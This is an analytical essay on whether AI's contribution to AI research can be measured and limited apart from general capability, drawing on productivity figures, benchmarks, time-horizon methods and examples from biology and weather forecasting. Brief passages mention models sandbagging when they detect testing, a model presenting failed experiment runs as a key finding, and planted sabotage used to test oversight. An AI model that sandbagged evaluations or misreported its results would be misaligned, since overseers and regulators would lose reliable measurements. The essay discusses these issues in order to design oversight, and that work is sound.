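The longest public record comes from Anthropic. The amount of code each of its engineers merged per day stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as the models worked for longer on their own. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's staff don't all agree about the quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

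OpenAI has increased the share of its research compute used for internal coding 100-fold. Chips that run coding agents can't run experiments at the same time, so OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth the experiments it gives up. This makes the increase more persuasive evidence than an opinion poll, though it measures how much compute OpenAI devotes to the agents, not how much it benefits from them.

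The polls also show large gains. Anthropic's figure of about four times is the median answer from 130 people on its research teams, who were asked in March 2026 how their output using Claude Mythos Preview compared with their output using no AI. In its wider survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found a median speed gain of three times, well above the 1.4 to 2 times that respondents reported for the value of their work. When METR asked the same question about different dates, respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

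### Why these figures overstate research progress

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would not have paid someone to spend four years on those errors, so the fixes were worth less than four years of an engineer's time. The same effect could help explain why METR's respondents reported a larger gain in speed than in value.

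The count also includes code for products, and fixing errors that customers run into does little to improve the next model. AI companies also have an interest in reporting impressive figures. Scientific American reports that sceptics see Anthropic's statements about self-improvement partly as a business strategy that draws regulators' attention to the frontier while the company keeps racing towards it.

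Self-reports have a different weakness, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. The best-known evidence is METR's trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

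The AI tools in that trial are long out of date. METR began a larger trial later in 2025, which found a speed-up of about 6% across the whole sample, but METR (2026) called its central estimate "likely a bad proxy" for the real effect. By then, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. AI was probably most useful for the missing people and tasks, so leaving them out lowers the estimate.

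Two other problems make the result harder to interpret. METR had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, according to Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. This may have changed who signed up. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on other things while they waited.

The survey estimates are therefore probably too high and the later trial's estimate too low. METR's staff, who knew about the gap between perceived and measured gains, gave the lowest answers of any group in its survey. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside estimate that falls between the survey and trial results, with research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic sped up about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

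Coding benchmarks may overstate progress too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model with an extrapolated task length of 40 hours would in practice manage only tasks of a little over an hour. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation rather than the benchmarks.

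### What do proofs contribute to machine learning?

AI models solved many famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. Like the drug candidate, most of these proofs are valuable in themselves but don't help build the next model. A theorem about prime numbers doesn't change how a network learns. Missing proofs also rarely hold back AI research, because engineers adopt training methods that work in experiments, whether or not anyone can explain why they work.

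Some mathematical results, however, do improve AI training directly. Every training run requires someone to choose settings, such as how much each step should change the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Trying many settings on a large model takes too much computing power, and the best settings for a small model usually don't suit a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) used a mathematical theory of very wide networks to find a way of building models so that the best settings stay nearly the same as the model grows. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and applied the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much computing power as the full training run. An AI that found results like this would contribute directly to the recursive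 loop.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, shows that the same system can make discoveries in both mathematics and engineering. Language models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the models then build on the best ones. The system found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than in the method mathematicians had used since 1969. It also found a better way to divide up the much larger multiplications in Gemini's training code. That made one piece of the code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the piece had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

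The second discovery is less interesting to a mathematician, but it is the one Google said saved training time on Gemini. A rule that banned using AI on training code but allowed using it on pure mathematics would easily distinguish the two discoveries, but it would not separate the abilities behind them, because the same search produced both.

### Does practice on checkable problems carry over?

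Mathematics may matter more to AI research as training material for models than as a source of theorems. Reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers can be checked reliably, and mathematics and coding provide a huge number of these. If training on them also makes a model better at AI research, a company could improve that ability without training on any AI research tasks.

Experiments have found that training a model on mathematics can improve some of its other skills, depending on the training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. The researchers then trained copies of one mid-sized model on mathematics alone. Those trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other areas,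 but those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general skills.

Whether practice in one area helps in another also seems to depend on what the model already knows. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) assembled about 92,000 checkable problems in six areas. Performance in mathematics, code and science rose even when the practice problems came from other areas. Performance in logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables rose much less unless the model practised on them directly. Cheng and colleagues point out that models see a great deal of mathematics, code and science in their first stage of training, and far less of the other three.

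This suggests that practice partly draws out skills that a model has already begun to learn. AI research could benefit in the same way, since training data includes plenty of published papers and code. But these experiments used models much smaller than frontier models and tested them on problems with known answers, whereas a researcher often has to decide which question to ask.

Evidence from 2026 gives some reason to doubt that gains in coding and mathematics extend to AI research. GPT-5.6 Sol is skilled at agentic tasks but scored close to chance on Baig and colleagues' test of research proposals. This result doesn't rule out transfer, because the model might have scored even worse without its practice on checkable problems. A better experiment would give one copy of a model extra training in mathematics and another copy the same amount of unrelated training, then compare them on a test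 of experiment design such as Jaffe and Sherburn's. A company could do this with a mid-sized model, and the result would help anyone drafting a ban.

### Is coding the core of research ability?

The best argument that gains in coding are already gains in AI research combines two of METR's findings about Anthropic. METR tentatively attributes most of the company's current acceleration to AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If both findings are right, AI has sped up research mostly by doing what people asked it to do, largely writing and fixing code and running experiments. A ban that exempted this work would have allowed most of the acceleration so far.

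The opposing view is that coding matters less as it gets faster, because other steps then take up most of the time. If coding takes up 60% of a research engineer's time and AI does not help with the rest, even instant coding would make the engineer at most 2.5 times as fast.

| Speed of coding | Speed of the engineer's work as a whole |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 |
| 8 times as fast | 2.1 times |
| 80 times as fast | 2.45 times |
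| Instant | 2.5 times |

The first eightfold gain in coding speed makes the engineer about 2.1 times as fast overall, while a further tenfold gain adds only about 17%. If labour accounts for half of research effort and chips for the rest, the 2.1-fold speedup raises total effort by about 45%. An eightfold gain in coding speed would produce the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff report only if coding had been about 86% of their work.

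AI may already do some coding and optimisation tasks so well that a model that programs better would add little unless it could also take on harder work. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on such tasks.

But the 60% is not fixed. *My picture of the present in AI* notes that people at AI companies move towards projects where AI helps most, which raises the share of their work that AI can speed up. Better AI coding can also relieve the next bottleneck. Anthropic expects human code review to become a bottleneck, and Claude now automatically reviews every proposed code change. In a retrospective test, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chat service.

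In the example above, even instant coding multiplies researchers' labour by only 2.5, while Cotra inferred a gain of fourfold or more from METR's finding. If Cotra's estimate is close, either coding is a much larger share of the work than the example assumes, or AI already helps with a good deal of other work.

Both views could be right about different periods. Coding seems to have driven much of the speed-up through 2026, but further gains should matter less wherever people still do the other steps. An exemption for coding would allow a large speed-up, but most of it has already happened, and each new model would add less. The exemption only works if the ban ensures that people still do some other essential step. If AI also takes over choosing and judging experiments, faster coding becomes valuable again, because the research no longer has to wait for a person.

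### Can a ban draw a line among checkable skills?

A third view is that checkable skills all improve together, so it makes little sense to ask which one matters most. Cunningham and colleagues expect this pattern in an early acceleration. Epoch AI has evidence of a common trend. The jump that came with reasoning models appeared on a mathematics-only index, as well as on the general capability index and METR's time horizon.

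If the same training makes AI better at mathematics and at all kinds of coding, a government can't ban improvements in AI research code without also giving up better mathematics and better software for hospitals.

Skills that improve together aren't necessarily inseparable. Companies train models on code and mathematics at the same time, so both would improve even if neither helped the other. Models needed practice on the logic puzzles to get better at them, which shows that a skill can lag when nobody trains for it, even if its answers can be checked. But Cheng and colleagues found that code and mathematics are among the skills that improve most easily from training on other skills, so they would be hard to separate.

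Coding for AI research is even harder to separate from other coding. Finding a debugging flag that crashes thousands of training jobs takes much the same skill as finding a fault that crashes a bank's servers. The AI work differs in the knowledge it requires, such as how training runs fail and which small improvements will still help in a larger model.

OpenAI already distinguishes research ability from at least one skill that depends heavily on code. It treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity, but none reaches its High threshold for AI self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). The two thresholds measure different things, so a model could pass one and not the other even if the underlying skills were closely related. Still, a regulator could similarly set its limit on what a model contributes to AI research as a whole. Better coding would then count against a model only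 to the extent that it made the model more useful for AI research, and a company could keep improving its coding products until they approached that limit.

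## Can research ability be measured apart from general capability?

Limiting how much a model can contribute to AI research requires a way to measure that contribution. If the measure simply rises with a model's overall ability, the limit is in effect a cap on general capability. It would block a model that had improved at everything, including medicine and law, although the main attraction of a targeted ban is that it spares such models. A regulator therefore needs a research score that can differ between two models of equal general ability. Differences in the score must also reflect differences in actual contribution to AI research, because a model could be unusually good at research puzzles and still contribute no more than its rivals to building the next model.

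### Subtracting general capability

A statistician would first predict each model's research score from its general capability index, then subtract that prediction from the actual score. A positive difference, or residual, means that the model does better at research than its general capability suggests.

Large remainders could still be noise, so they need two further checks. The same models should have similar remainders on another research test with different tasks. Among models with the same index score, those with higher remainders should also speed up real AI development more.

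The table gives an invented example. A model with an index score of 150 has a predicted research score of 40, and the prediction rises by 2 for each additional index point. The last column shows how many times as fast a research team worked with the model as without it.

| Model | General index | Predicted research score | Actual score | Remainder | Remainder on another test | Speed-up of a research team |
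|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 40 | 42 | +2 | +1 | 1.2 |
| B | 155 | 50 | 44 | −6 | −5 | 1.2 |
| C | 160 | 60 | 66 | +6 | +7 | 1.5 |
| D | 165 | 70 | 68 | −2 | −3 | 1.5 |

Although the index accounts for 86% of the variation in research scores here, B does worse than it predicts on both tests, and C does better. The best predictions from the index alone are speed-ups of 1.29 for B and 1.41 for C, but the actual speed-ups are 1.2 and 1.5. A regulator could reasonably restrict C and leave B alone. If the other test had given B a remainder of +5 and C a remainder of −4, the pattern in the first test would have been noise.

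Four models are far too few for a real test, and the actual datasets aren't much larger. The biggest one discussed below covers 26 models, many of them successive versions from the same few companies.

The result also depends on which index is subtracted. The ECI leans towards programming and mathematics, which are partly research skills, so subtracting it also removes some research ability. A small remainder might then mean only that the index already measures research. If a ban is meant to spare medicine and law, an index built from those and similar fields would be a fairer baseline.

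### Benchmarks built from research tasks

Three benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 tested AI agents on pieces of machine learning research.

| Benchmark | Origin | What the agent does | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | OpenAI, 2024 | Enters 75 past data-science competitions from the website Kaggle | The best agent earned a medal in about 17% of them |
| RE-Bench | METR, 2024 | Works on seven open-ended engineering problems, such as making training code faster | Agents beat experts when both had two hours, and narrowly lost when both had eight |
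| PaperBench | OpenAI, 2025 | Reproduces 20 machine learning papers from scratch | The best agent met 21% of the marking scheme |

The benchmarks differ in how closely they resemble the work of a frontier laboratory. Many Kaggle competitions ask for predictions from a table of data or a set of images, a skill as useful to a hospital as to an AI company. Reproducing a paper tests whether an agent can carry out research, but someone else has already chosen the question and found that the idea works. RE-Bench comes closest, and METR later added RE-Bench tasks to the set it uses to measure time horizons.

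Burtsev considers that all three measure parts of the recursive loop. None shows how a gain in research ability affects later AI development, the hardest of the checks above.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that treats AI research as its own field. GDPx has 11 domains, including recursive self-improvement, software engineering and alignment, as well as unrelated fields such as biology and law. A regulator would want this layout because the same benchmark supplies both the research score and the baseline to compare it with. But GDPx has only 206 tasks, or about 19 per domain if spread evenly. If each task were pass or fail, a model that passed half of 19 tasks would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way, which could hide most differences between rival models.

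### Time horizons

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve of the form

log-odds of success = ability − slope × log₂(minutes a person needs)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are zero when the chance of success is 50%. If a model's ability is 6 and the slope is 1, the log-odds are zero on tasks that take people 64 minutes, and that length is the model's time horizon. On tasks that take people twice as long, its chance of success is 27%.

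Kinniment and colleagues report that models' time horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. On the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours. The models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. According to Newsroom America, they failed to design a useful evaluation and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

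The time horizon would make a poor legal limit because it is least precise for the best models. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had passed so many of the tasks that those remaining could hardly distinguish it from a much better one. From May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

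Longer tasks would help, but researchers have to time people doing them. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to include the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model measured at 16 hours could have a true horizon of 7 hours or 37 hours.

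Equal multiples of the horizon don't represent equal improvements either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, whereas difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Claude's horizon rose about 22-fold in the year to March 2025 and eightfold in the next, but most of the earlier rise was in the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

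### Measuring research by its cost

An expenditure horizon compares AI with people by money instead of time. It is the most that AI agents can spend before people would achieve more with the next dollar. METR's July 2026 experiment on speeding up the training of a small model suggests that the horizon for that task is a few thousand dollars per run.

Burtsev defines research capability in terms of cost. An evaluator would choose a fixed set of research tasks, hold the required quality and the prices of chips and labour constant, and track how far the lowest cost of completing each task falls. If the cost of a task falls from $800 to $100, it has halved three times. The gain in capability is the average number of halvings across tasks.

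This measure would still work after models could do every task, because the cost of doing the tasks could keep falling. It would also detect a method that makes an equally good AI researcher cheaper to run, which a test of ability alone would miss. Its weakness is that the set of tasks is fixed, so it would become less relevant as researchers moved on to other problems.

### Giving people different models

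A controlled trial is the most direct way to measure what a model contributes. METR's earlier trials had trouble because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving every participant AI and randomising which model they get.

Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts a finished model. Some used Claude Opus 4.6 and others used the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so it was 1.8 times as fast.

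That is close to what a ban would need to measure, which is how much more a new model contributes to AI research than an old one when the people stay the same. But the pilot used a single optimisation task, the kind of work at which AI is already strongest. It also measured people's active time rather than how many chips each group used.

METR would also have to run the comparison on work outside AI to separate research ability from general capability. If Fable 5 also made people 1.8 times as fast at optimizing payroll software, the trial would have measured general programming skill. If it made them only 1.2 times as fast, the rest of the gain would come from something specific to AI research.

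### Is there one common factor?

The ECI is the best evidence that a single general ability underlies most test results. Like the time horizon, it uses item-response theory, statistical methods that estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the same results. A single score would be of little use if a model's mathematics results did not help predict its coding results. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models with higher ECI scores design better experiments, so the index also tracks at least one research skill well.

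Nguyen and Fithian found further support within METR's software tasks. METR's usual method gives each model two numbers, an ability and a slope. A simpler version gives all models the same slope, so only ability varies. On 11 of 12 measures, the simpler version better predicted results on tasks held back from the analysis. But Nguyen and Fithian still had to allow for some models being better at particular tasks than the model's ability and the task's difficulty would predict.

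Scores can rise together simply because developers train each new model with more computing power and better methods, and work on every skill that customers want. Children's height and vocabulary also rise together as they age, though neither limits the other. Comparing models released at about the same time removes much of this effect.

Such models differ slightly but fairly consistently in coding and mathematics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch AI's index by subject.

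| Model | Overall index | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

Astra leads by two points overall but trails by three in software engineering. Epoch AI has measured progress at the frontier at 14 points a year, so this five-point swing equals about four months of progress. Kan and colleagues report the same pattern on a different test, GDPx, with a later version of the model. They rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but describe it as bad at software engineering. The statistical check is meant to detect a remainder like this, which persists across tests and model versions, but this one is in programming rather than in AI research as a whole.

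Epoch AI's trials on its own work found a much larger gap. Its staff gave models some of their own regular tasks, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics, and marked the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. A score of 100% meant that the task could be automated. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in the November round. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on the index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

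If general ability were all that mattered, two models that tie on the index should have done about equally well. But it isn't clear that the gap between them is stable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that their predecessors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, tied at 65% in the October round. Either Anthropic's new version improved at this work far more than its index score suggests, or the results vary a lot from round to round. Even a stable gap would be hard to interpret, because the tasks include a lot besides AI research, such as making charts.

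The available tests of research taste give conflicting results. GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance when judging Baig and colleagues' research proposals but came first in *The Tasteful Agent*. Judging a whole proposal may be a different skill from choosing the next step in a project, or the difference may partly be noise. Either way, the two tests would have led a regulator to opposite conclusions about Sol.

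### From the test to the laboratory

Even an accurate research score might not predict what a model does in a real laboratory. METR writes self-contained tasks that a program can score. It times skilled people who are new to the problem, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone familiar with the project might need much less time. When METR had people judge the agents' work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, performance dropped substantially.

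The gap between benchmarks and real work may also be growing. Naam finds that between June and October 2026, the length of tasks OpenAI's models could do reliably inside the company grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks implied.

Automatic scoring can miss errors in research, as one failure in Epoch AI's trials shows. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues describe how it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A program that checked whether the experiment had run and produced a report might well have passed this work. In a laboratory, the mistake could have led researchers to investigate a weakness that did not exist.

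Tests based on real work also become too easy as models improve. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its trials because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Evaluators can replace such tasks with harder ones, but the new scores are then hard to compare with the old ones. METR found that even its time-horizon trend depended somewhat on the mix of tasks.

Under a ban, a company would want its model to score low on research and high on everything else, a problem these tests were not designed for. Developers now sometimes train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes the models look better than they are. To make a model look worse at research, a company could leave the tested tasks out of its training and use similar tasks that the regulator had not thought of. Keeping the test secret would make this harder, but the company knows better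 than any regulator which research tasks matter. A model may also underperform on purpose if it can tell that it is being tested.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers were sceptical about red lines. One of the 25 respondents thought that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion people are worried about. For example, a ban on scoring above 70% on RE-Bench would be easy to enforce, but a model could cross that line without bringing self-sustaining acceleration any closer.

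### Measuring the laboratory instead

Another option is to measure how much AI contributes to research inside a company. This avoids having to separate research ability from general capability, because the work being measured is already AI research.

Epoch AI has published a scale for how much of a task AI does. Anthropic used it to report that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. Bodkin and colleagues quote the definition of leading as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a person supervises, corrects and approves. More than 90% of the work was at the level of "AI collaborates" or higher.

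These percentages measure who does the work, not how much faster it goes. If the work that Claude led took people no time and everything else went at its old pace, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because supervision takes time. The share can also rise without a better model if staff get used to delegating more.

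Chan and colleagues (2026) proposed a wider set of measures, including AI's performance on research tests, improvements in computing efficiency and staff views. They also suggested checking whether people or automated reviewers had caught past defects, and secretly directing an AI to sabotage experiments to see whether anyone notices. OpenAI has published some figures of this kind, such as how quickly its teams run experiments and how often people have to step in during tasks of different lengths.

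Bodkin and colleagues object that most of these measures lag behind events and that nobody has said what value would be too high. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its figures would trigger limits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a different test that would give a clear result. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as a change to the training method, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. The test measures whether people still understand the research, so a company could fail it with a mediocre model or pass it with an excellent one. It would slow research mainly where AI produces more than people can follow.

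METR's October assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough measurement of an organization so far. Cotra explains that its main published measure of progress was an internal version of the ECI. Finding an individual model's research ability requires subtracting its general capability, but general capability is what a company's research produces, so how fast it rises is evidence of how productive that research has become. Chips and staff also contribute to the rise, so METR had to estimate how much of it came from AI.

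### Models, organizations or neither?

Today, an individual model's research ability can be measured only partly apart from its general capability. Tests can show that one leading model is relatively better at programming and another at mathematics, and these differences seem consistent across tests. Tests can't yet reliably show which of two equally capable models is the better AI researcher. The tests of judgement are small and give conflicting results, and none has been shown to predict contributions to real AI development.

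AI's role in a company's research can be measured separately from general capability, but only with access to the company's records. The result comes late and depends on the company's chips, staff and habits, so a regulator can't use it to decide which model to restrict. It could still prompt closer scrutiny of the company's newest models.

Before a company used a new model in its research, outside evaluators could run a trial like METR's pilot. They would give research teams either the new model or the previous one, on several secret tasks from AI development and several from other fields. A large gain on the AI tasks would count towards the limit, and results on the other tasks would show how much of that gain was general. Eight hours of each participant's time would cost little compared with training a frontier model, but each task would need enough participants to give a precise result.

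The safety case for a ban holds whether or not research ability can be separated from general capability, because a limit on research ability would still catch a model that speeds up AI research by improving at everything. But the more closely research ability follows general capability, the more useful progress the ban would stop along with recursive self-improvement. We can't tell from existing models how closely the two have to be linked, because their developers were trying to raise both. A developer that tried to raise one and hold down the other might get a very different result.

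## Could AI be kept for other sciences if its machine learning research were limited?

The main promise of a targeted ban is that medicine, materials science and climate science could keep their AI while the loop of AI improving AI weakened. Developers would have to limit a model's AI research ability while improving its other abilities. This is easy for AI systems that do a single scientific job. It is much harder for general models such as Claude and GPT, because much of their scientific work is itself machine learning. They write programs that learn from data, which is also what AI companies hire researchers to do.

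### Systems that predict but can't do research

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks, work that earned its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It can't read a paper, write code or suggest an experiment. Even if its predictions became perfect, it would be no better at AI research, so every improvement to it is a narrow skill gain.

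The best recent example is the same company's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones. The developers trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain equal to about a decade of progress at the usual rate. A 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, so forecasters can now consider 1,000 possible scenarios for each storm.

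Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, through September 6 of the 2026 season, the model's predictions of storms' paths beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by up to 30% at five days. It only matched the center on storm strength, and an established method that combines several models did better. In early October, it correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, according to Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

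A regulator could exempt specialized systems such as weather forecasters without testing their research ability, because a system that only turns weather data into forecasts can't do AI research. But the regulator couldn't exempt every specialized system, because one that only speeds up training code would help AI improve itself. The regulator would have to specify which specialties are allowed.

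The engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out a theory behind this approach before today's general models existed. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a bounded task. A system that translates text or designs aircraft does not need to include the systems used to develop AI. Its developers can build and test it elsewhere, then release a stable product. That product can still contain a great deal of knowledge. A translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of chemistry and history, but training would focus that knowledge on translating.

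Drexler expected AI services to automate AI research as well, and he did not propose to stop that recursive loop. He thought this basic research could be "open-ended, recursive, and fast, yet non-problematic" because the applications would stand outside it. A ban could use his separation to keep the applications and remove the automated research behind them. New applications would then arrive more slowly, since in Drexler's account the automated services produce them. Under such a ban the forecasts would continue, but the next improvement would depend on people like the 32 who wrote the hurricane paper working without AI help.

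### When the science is machine learning

General models now do some of this work themselves. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 worked largely autonomously on a genomics project for more than a week, with only high-level input from people. It assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a model to identify cells that do the same job in distantly related animals. That model outperformed one recently published in *Science* that was 100 times as large.

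An AI company would be at least as interested in the hundredfold reduction in size as a biologist would be in the match between cells, because much of its own researchers' work is getting more from smaller models.

Google researchers have found the same overlap across several fields. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a scientific program and a search procedure chooses which versions to develop further. The researchers developed the system on Kaggle's data-science competitions, then tried it on six kinds of scientific problem. For combining data on single cells from different laboratories, it produced 87 methods, 40 of which beat everything on the public leaderboard. In a test on past data, its forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United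 States had an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the official forecast that combines the work of dozens of expert teams.

The other four were labelling satellite images, forecasting time series, predicting the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish, and solving difficult integrals. Only solving integrals clearly involves no learning from data, so a strict ban on AI doing machine learning could rule out the other five. That proportion overstates the share of science at risk, because Aygün and colleagues chose problems whose solutions a computer can score, and machine learning is unusually good at those.

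General models can also help science without training any models. Anthropic's protein designers found that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. Working alone with existing protein-design tools, it chose where a drug should bind, ran the tools and recovered from failures. It produced strong candidates for nine of the 14 target proteins. In another test, Mythos 5 predicted whether altered versions of a virus shell used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. By reasoning alone, it did better than a model built specifically for proteins.

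These two results favor a ban that targets machine learning research, which could permit both kinds of work, over one that allows only specialized systems. A general model did better than the specialist in one case and operated the specialists in the other.

### Which skills carry over to language models?

Anthropic's biology evaluation shows how closely work in biology can resemble machine learning research. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplies RNA sequences with scores from an unidentified experiment. The model has two hours and a graphics chip to learn what makes a sequence score well, predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones. Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5 beat more than 90% of them at prediction and, on average, more than three quarters at design.

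Nobody tells the participants what the RNA does, so knowledge of biology is of limited use. They have to find patterns in a small dataset, design a suitable network and decide how far to trust its predictions. Except that the data concerns RNA, this could be a test of AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experiment design also gave each researcher a single chip and a score to improve.

The virus-shell test also involved judging whether data would help, another skill that both jobs need. Some attempts included training data from a different type of the virus, which could mislead the model. Several earlier Claude models did worse with these data than without them, but Mythos 5 did about as well either way. Someone choosing text to train a language model also has to recognise data that will do more harm than good.

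*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of shared skills. It organised nine AI agents into a team that shares results and criticises proposals before using computing power on them. It compared this team with Autoresearch, a system in which one agent works alone, using the same underlying model throughout.

| Task | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 24 biomedical machine learning problems (average percentile on public leaderboards) | 66 | 74 |
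| Predicting how mutations affect one viral protein (correlation with experiments) | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Training a small language model (experiments needed to reach the same result) | 65 | 34 |

One change in how the agents worked improved all three. Gao and colleagues also removed four features of the agent team, one at a time, on three biomedical tasks and the language-model task. Each removal worsened the results on all four tasks, although the feature that mattered most varied. A change that makes agents better at machine learning for biology can therefore also make them better at AI research, at least at this scale. Each language-model experiment lasted only five minutes on one chip, and a frontier training run poses problems that never arise in so short a run.

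The next table shows what a small scientific project does and does not share with frontier language models. Large biology models fall between the two.

| Skill | Small scientific model | Large biology model | Frontier language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data and setting up a fair test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Designing a network and tuning its training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Telling a real improvement from chance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
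| Knowledge of cells, proteins or genes | Usually | Yes | Little |
| Predicting from small models how a large one will perform | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Splitting training across many chips | Rarely | Yes, often hundreds | Yes, far more |
| Preparing enormous collections of text | No | No | Yes |
| Designing AI chips | No | No | Some companies do |

Some biology models also go through large-scale pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset. *BioNeMo Framework* (St. John, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes NVIDIA's software for training biology models, which builds on Megatron-LM, the company's library for training language models. The software trained a protein model with three billion parameters on 256 chips in 4.2 days. ESM3, a protein model with 98 billion parameters, took about 10^24 operations to train. At the same speed, those 256 chips would have needed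 about eight months, so anyone building a model of this size has to coordinate many more chips.

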